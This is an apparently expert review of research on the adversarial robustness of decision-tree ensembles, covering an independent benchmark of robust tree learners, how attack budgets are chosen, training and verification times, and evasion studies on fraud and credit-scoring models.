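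The researchers also trained an XGBoost model to recognize breast cancer from measurements of cell samples. One feature describes dents in the cell outlines, and more dents usually mean a higher risk. As this feature rose, with all other features fixed at certain values, the predicted risk dropped sharply and then jumped back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

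Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete, even for trees of depth 4. Nevertheless, a mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver handled most ensembles of up to 1,000 trees within about an hour and a half, and it found glitches in almost every published model tested.

A model that is monotonic in a feature cannot have a glitch in that feature, so XGBoost's monotonic option would have prevented the one in the cancer model. That option does not help where the risk really does rise and then fall. The gap rule for large-spread ensembles keeps two trees from causing a narrow glitch together, but a single tree can still cause one because it can have two close thresholds on the same feature. Chandra and colleagues leave open how to train ensembles without glitches.

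## What robust training gains and costs in side-by-side tests

Most comparisons of robust tree learners come from researchers testing their own method, who also chose the data, the perturbation sizes and the settings of the competing methods. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos developed none of the methods they compared in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, posted in July 2025. They measured each model's accuracy with and without attacks, its training time and the time needed to check its robustness.

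### Eight methods on six data sets

The comparison covers two ordinary methods, random forests and gradient boosting, and six alternatives:

- GROOT forests
- forests that use the four-case method of Chen and colleagues to choose worst-case splits
- XGBoost with the same kind of splits
- TREANT forests
- provable boosting, the method of Andriushchenko and Hein
- forests trained on data with random noise, as a simple baseline.

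Three of the data sets are small: 178 wines of three types, 351 radar readings (ionosphere) and 1,000 German borrowers. The other three are the Adult census records, a Microsoft data set on malware infections and the IEEE-CIS data on payment fraud. Gerlach and colleagues drew at most 10,000 samples from each of these three. They trained every model seven times and always used the same test set, so the repetitions reduce the effect of chance in training but not in the choice of test inputs.

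For each method, an optimizer looked for settings that gave both high accuracy and high adversarial accuracy on held-out data. These settings included the training ε, so a method could train against larger or smaller changes than those in the final test. The open-source solver SCIP checked the models exactly, using the MILP of Kantchelian and colleagues. Each method had 48 hours per data set on one processor core for training, tuning and checking. TREANT and the noisy forests have no results on the three largest data sets, mostly because TREANT ran out of time and the noisy forests had other problems as well.

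### How the study chose ε

Researchers have usually picked ε by intuition or copied it from earlier papers. Gerlach and colleagues instead searched for the ε that gives an attacker a success rate of about 10% against an ordinary forest:

success rate at ε = 1 − (adversarial accuracy at ε) / (accuracy without an attack)

A forest with an accuracy of 80% and an adversarial accuracy of 72%, for example, has a success rate of 10%. They kept the target low because attack detectors are more likely to notice large changes. The search works as follows:

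1. It trains an ordinary forest on 80% of the data.
2. It starts with a guess for ε, and the solver checks whether an evasion within that distance exists for each of the remaining inputs.
3. It computes the success rate and uses the slope of the curve to estimate a better ε. If this takes too many steps, it draws a straight line between the best guess that was too low and the best guess that was too high.
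4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the success rate is within two percentage points of the target or the guesses are about a millionth apart.

The search also stores the smallest evasion found for each input. Suppose the first guess is 0.05 and the second is 0.02. Inputs with no evasion within 0.05 have none within 0.02 either, and an input for which the solver has already found an evasion with a change of 0.015 needs no second check. The solver rechecks only the inputs whose smallest known evasion is between 0.02 and 0.05.

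Solving time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. Deeper trees led to a smaller ε on the census, credit and fraud data, while the number of trees hardly affected ε once there were enough of them. One can therefore estimate ε with a forest of the intended depth but far fewer trees. Using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster.

The final comparison uses new forests, tuned for robustness as well as accuracy, and many of them miss the 10% target. Based on the published medians, the success rate against the ordinary forest is 11% on wine and 10% on ionosphere, but 4% on German credit, 1% on the census data, 29% on malware and 87% on fraud. Ten repetitions of the search for ε gave almost identical values, so random variation in ε does not explain the fraud result. The success rate may rise so steeply around that ε that a slightly different forest could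 move it from 10% to 87%. If so, testing at a single ε is a poor way to measure a model's robustness on these data.

### Accuracy with and without attacks

Each entry in the table gives the median accuracy without an attack, followed by the median adversarial accuracy, both in percent.

| Data | ε | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Forest, worst-case splits | Provable boosting | XGBoost, worst-case splits |
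|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.05 | 97 / 86 | 97 / 86 | 95 / 88 | 94 / 83 | 95 / 87 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 | 92 / 83 | 94 / 92 | 94 / 88 | 92 / 90 | 91 / 80 |
| German credit | 0.06 | 73 / 70 | 70 / 69 | 74 / 71 | 73 / 72 | 73 / 70 |
| Census (Adult) | 0.0033 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 84 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 |
| Malware infections | 0.007 | 58 / 41 | 59 / 58 | 60 / 57 | 60 / 60 | 59 / 46 |
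| Payment fraud (IEEE-CIS) | 0.00015 | 77 / 10 | 77 / 76 | 76 / 73 | 78 / 78 | 74 / 41 |

On average, robust training did not reduce accuracy in the absence of an attack. The median accuracies of the ordinary forest, the GROOT forest and provable boosting all average 80.3% without an attack. Under attack, they average 62.3%, 77.5% and 78.0%, respectively. Most of the robust methods' gain under attack comes from the fraud data. On the other five data sets, the ordinary forest averages 72.8% under attack, and the two robust methods average about five points higher.

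The loss of accuracy is probably small because the values of ε are small. If the features run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.00015 on a payment amount between 0 and 10,000 euros is a change of 1.50 euros. A learner can often protect a split against such a change by moving the threshold slightly, into a gap between nearby values, and still separate the same training points. At an ε of 0.2 or 0.3, it often has to give up useful splits, which is why earlier comparisons found larger losses.

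The differences on the small data sets are uncertain. The ionosphere test set has about 70 inputs, so GROOT's lead of nine percentage points over the ordinary forest amounts to about six inputs. In the wine test set, a single input accounts for almost three percentage points.

Vos and Verwer reported that GROOT was faster and more robust on structured data than earlier methods. The independent test confirmed that it was faster, but not that it was more robust. Provable boosting did better under attack on four of the six data sets and GROOT on two, mostly by small margins.

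XGBoost with worst-case splits did much worse than the other robust methods on the fraud and malware data, and Gerlach and colleagues say they do not know why. Forests with worst-case splits reached 73% on the fraud data, compared with 41% for XGBoost, which suggests that the problem lies in how worst-case splits work with boosting. One possible cause is that the learner calculates leaf values and derivatives from unaltered training points, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein's approach does not. Nobody has tested whether this explains the result on the fraud data.

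### Robust models that give one answer

A model that always gives the same answer cannot be evaded, so a learner can raise its adversarial accuracy by predicting the majority class more often. Gerlach and colleagues tuned for accuracy as well, hoping to prevent this, but they suspect it still happened with some ordinary boosted models on the fraud data, because results varied widely between repetitions and some models were less accurate and more robust than others. The median boosted model had an accuracy of 76% and an adversarial accuracy of 3%.

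The published figures leave open whether the robust models on the fraud data have the same problem. In the full data set, 3.5% of 590,540 payments are fraudulent, as Zeng, Bi and colleagues report in *FraudBench* (2026). For the smaller sample, Gerlach and colleagues moved the class ratio toward what they call the log ratio, so that a ratio of e² to e would become 2 to 1. They do not report the resulting shares, and the formula gives different answers depending on which numbers go into it:

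- The class sizes, about 569,900 and 20,700, have logarithms of 13.3 and 9.9. Legitimate payments would then make up 57% of the sample.
- The percentages, 96.5 and 3.5, have logarithms of 4.57 and 1.25. Legitimate payments would then make up 78.5%.

In the first case, GROOT and provable boosting are far better than a constant answer. In the second, a constant answer would match or beat every model in the table, and would score exactly the 78% that provable boosting scores with and without an attack. The class shares, or the percentage of frauds that each model catches, would show which case is true.

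The German credit data set has 700 good borrowers and 300 bad ones, so always predicting "good" is about 70% accurate. GROOT does no better, with 70% accuracy without an attack and 69% with one, and the best result under attack, 72%, is only slightly better. The census results are more useful, because always giving the same answer would be right for only about three quarters of the people.

The paper defines adversarial accuracy as the share of samples whose prediction stays the same under every allowed change, whether or not that prediction is correct, so a model that always gives the same answer would score 100%. The results do not fit this definition. The paper reports 42 pairs of accuracy and adversarial accuracy, and adversarial accuracy is never the higher of the two. Under the written definition, a census model with 85% accuracy could easily have stable predictions on 95% of its inputs.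 The formula for the success rate would also give negative values for such a model. The reported figures therefore almost certainly count only inputs that the model classifies correctly, which is the usual definition.

### Tuning, sample size and categories

On wine, German credit and the census data, the ordinary forest was about as robust as most of the specialized models. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that tuning an ordinary forest for robustness is sometimes enough. The attack success rates give this some support. Attacks succeeded about 10% of the time against the forests used to set ε, while against the forests tuned for robustness they succeeded 4% of the time on German credit and 1% on the census data. On the fraud and malware data, however, attacks succeeded more often against the tuned forests. The comparison doesn't include a forest tuned only for accuracy, so it doesn't show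 directly how much tuning for robustness contributed.

The limit of 10,000 samples leaves less than 2% of the fraud data. A larger sample would usually lower the ceiling on adversarial accuracy and widen the gap in training time. If provable boosting tries every threshold, its training time grows quadratically with the number of samples, so the 47 minutes it took on the sample would become almost four months on the full data. In practice, one would have to limit the thresholds or the data.

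Gerlach and colleagues replaced categories with whole numbers, so the L∞ distance between two categories depends on the arbitrary order of their codes. If occupations are coded 1 to 14, changing occupation 3 to 4 counts as a small change and changing 3 to 12 as a large one. With values of ε this small, the attacker usually cannot change a category at all. Crossing a threshold halfway between two neighbouring codes requires moving the value by half a step. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0033 allows this only if a feature has more than about 150 categories. The census test therefore treats most categories as fixed, including those that a real applicant could easily lie about.

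### Time to train and time to check

The next table gives the median time in seconds to train one model with its final settings, excluding the search for those settings.

| Data | Ordinary forest | GROOT forest | Forest, worst-case splits | XGBoost, worst-case splits | Provable boosting | TREANT forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 11.3 | 539 |
| Ionosphere | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 36.4 | 2,905 |
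| German credit | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 15.4 | 1,443 |
| Census (Adult) | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 287 | – |
| Malware infections | 0.62 | 3.20 | 4.06 | 14.1 | 442 | – |
| Payment fraud | 0.32 | 2.51 | 2.20 | 3.14 | 2,823 | – |

GROOT took 2 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary forest, but still only a few seconds. Provable boosting took 27 times as long as GROOT on German credit and more than 1,100 times as long on the fraud data, and its accuracy under attack was two percentage points higher. TREANT was even slower and no more robust than the faster methods.

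Part of this order reverses when the models are ranked by how long they take to check. The solver needed between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds per model, depending mainly on the data, and the slowest model on each data set took about 100 times as long as the fastest. Ordinary boosted models and XGBoost with worst-case splits were the quickest to check. Ordinary, GROOT and worst-case forests took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted models. Provable boosting was the slowest of the boosted models but was often faster than those forests, by a factor of up to ten. TREANT forests took about as long as provable boosting.

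As a result, checking GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them, while checking provable boosting models took about a tenth of their training time. Tuning requires both steps for every candidate. Suppose someone tries 100 settings on the fraud data and these rough ratios hold. With GROOT, training takes 2.5 seconds per candidate and checking takes 25 to 250 seconds, so the whole search takes between 46 minutes and 7 hours. With provable boosting, it takes about 86 hours. GROOT is still much faster, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of 1,100 for training alone to between 12 and 113 for the whole search. Checking fewer inputs during tuning or using a faster approximate check would restore some of that advantage.

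It is unclear why checking times differ. The optimizer chose different depths and numbers of trees for each method, and model size alone has a large effect on solving time. Gerlach and colleagues think that where each method places its splits also matters, but separating the two effects would require models of equal size.

### Scores from different papers

On tabular data, ε ranges from 0.00015 in the fraud test to 0.3 or more in tests on the breast cancer data, a factor of about 2,000. Adversarial accuracies measured at such different ε cannot be ranked together, even when the data set and the learner are the same. On ionosphere, Gerlach and colleagues report 92% for GROOT forests at an ε of 0.04, and Guo and colleagues report 79.5% for FPRDT at an ε of 0.2. GROOT's figure is 12.5 points higher, but when Guo and colleagues tested both methods under the same conditions, the GROOT forest did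 slightly worse than FPRDT.

Even equal values of ε can allow different changes. Rajhans and Khawarey measured ε in standard deviations, so their 0.3 differs from an ε of 0.3 on features scaled from 0 to 1. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, applied an ε of 2.2 to unscaled data on card payments. In one altered payment, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time changed by 2.2 seconds out of 48,884. The 28 anonymized features also moved by 2.2 each, one of them from −2.14 to −4.34. The attack was therefore negligible on the amount and time but very strong on the anonymized features.

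The measures also differ. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) defines "robust accuracy" as the share of one class that the model still classifies correctly under attack. A model that assigns every input to that class would score 100%, but its adversarial accuracy over both classes would equal that class's share of the data.

### Attacks on tree models in finance

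Several studies from 2025 and 2026 attacked ordinary trees on financial data. Fok and colleagues altered frauds so that they evaded a logistic regression model, then tried them on a random forest they had not used in the attack. The forest misclassified 34 of 36. Djilani and colleagues used TabPFN and TabICL, large models pretrained to classify tables, to create evasions that also worked against random forests and XGBoost. An attacker may therefore not need access to the tree model, although both studies allowed the attacker to make large changes.

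Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, attacked a single tree, a random forest and two kinds of boosted ensemble, XGBoost and CatBoost, on credit card applications, using only the predicted labels. The attack succeeded on about 96% of inputs for all four models. For comparison, the paper lists an earlier attack on a decision tree that succeeded on 32%. The new attack may be better, but it was also allowed large changes. It could take up to ten steps of size 0.1 and used all ten on these data, so the result doesn't show that small changes are enough to evade the models.

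Single trees can be fragile even when the attacker may change only one feature. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) examined collections of small trees with almost equal accuracy on the same data. It used two credit data sets and COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants, with all features converted to yes-or-no values. Flipping one value per input reduced accuracy by at least 60% for all but one tree. Flipping "income above 50,000" may represent a change of one euro or many thousands, so the result does not show how robust the trees are to small changes in income.

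The large accuracy losses reported in Baviskar (2025), *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, deserve little weight. Baviskar trained LightGBM to predict defaults on loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform. At an ε of 0.1, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 59.4% for loans made in calm markets and from 99.7% to 61.6% for loans made in volatile ones. Before the attack, the models' ranking of defaulting and repaid loans was perfect to four decimal places. Nobody can predict defaults that well, so the features probably included information recorded after the loan was made, such as payments received. The attack also estimated gradients in the same way as ZOO, which works poorly on trees.

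### Valid records and realistic attackers

Zeng and colleagues tested whether altered financial records would still be valid. For example, a loan's monthly instalment must be consistent with its amount, interest rate and term. They attacked XGBoost and a neural network with Square Attack, at an ε of 0.1 on features scaled by their standard deviations. They scored each model with all the altered records, then again after filtering out the invalid ones.

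They measure performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what share of flagged cases are actually fraud as the model catches more of the fraud. Accuracy would be misleading because fraud is rare. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of all cases that are fraud.

| Data | Positive cases | XGBoost, all records | Neural network, all records | XGBoost, after filtering | Neural network, after filtering |
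|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.17% | 0.774 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.651 |
| Payment fraud (IEEE-CIS) | 3.5% | 0.037 | 0.109 | 0.548 | 0.432 |
| Loan defaults (Lending Club) | 20% | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.360 | 0.305 |
| Simulated card fraud | 0.6% | 0.109 | 0.003 | 0.678 | 0.625 |

On the IEEE-CIS data, XGBoost does worse than the neural network on all records but better after filtering. Its score on all records, 0.037, is about what a random ranking would get. On the Lending Club data, neither model comes close to a perfect ranking even after filtering, which is further reason to doubt Baviskar's perfect ranking.

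The filtered scores make the models look safer than they are. Only 3.2% of the altered IEEE-CIS records in the XGBoost test were valid, so the filter removed nearly all of them. But an attacker who knows the rules would follow them from the start. When Zeng and colleagues built the rules into an attack on the neural network and let it change only features that a borrower controls, the number of valid evasions on the Lending Club data rose from about 4 to 2,832. That attack needs gradients, so it does not work on XGBoost, and the study has no comparable result for trees.

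The choice of attack mattered even where the attacks had no rules to break. On the first card fraud data set, XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump searches for the nearest evasion instead of staying within a fixed distance, so it may have made larger changes than Square Attack did. An exact check at the same ε would show how much of the difference comes from Square Attack missing evasions.

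A fraudster also faces limits that are not modelled in these attacks. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) assume that the fraudster can choose some features of a payment, such as the amount, but not those that the bank calculates from the history of the card or the payment terminal. Every attempt is a real payment, and a failed one may get the card blocked. Their attacker uses reinforcement learning to adjust each payment according to whether the detector accepted the previous one. The detector combines a random forest or a neural network with a rule that rejects extreme values. The table gives the percentage of fraudulent payments accepted.

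| Data and features outside the attacker's control | Forest, first 300 attempts | Forest, first 4,000 | Neural network, first 300 | Neural network, first 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, none | 15 | 75 | 72 | 89 |
| Simulated payments, card and terminal history | 24 | 28 | 79 | 97 |
| Real payments, none | 87 | 91 | 87 | 93 |
| Real payments, three quarters of the features | 46 | 64 | 88 | 96 |

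When the attacker could not control the card and terminal history, the forest accepted 28% of the simulated frauds, not much more than the 18% of ordinary frauds it missed. The neural network missed 19% of ordinary frauds but accepted 97% of the simulated ones. Kantchelian and colleagues had found a random forest easier to evade than a neural network, but their attacker knew the whole model and could change every pixel. A forest can therefore resist an attacker who has to learn by trial and error but still be easy to evade for someone who knows its thresholds.

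None of these finance studies trained trees with GROOT, provable boosting or any other robust method. Zeng and colleagues used adversarial training only for the neural network, and *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested it on logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer. None of the studies measured a detector in live use either. The fraud results of Gerlach and colleagues are therefore the closest evidence on whether robust trees would help a bank. Those results come from 10,000 resampled payments and an attacker who can change hundreds of features, each by a tiny amount.
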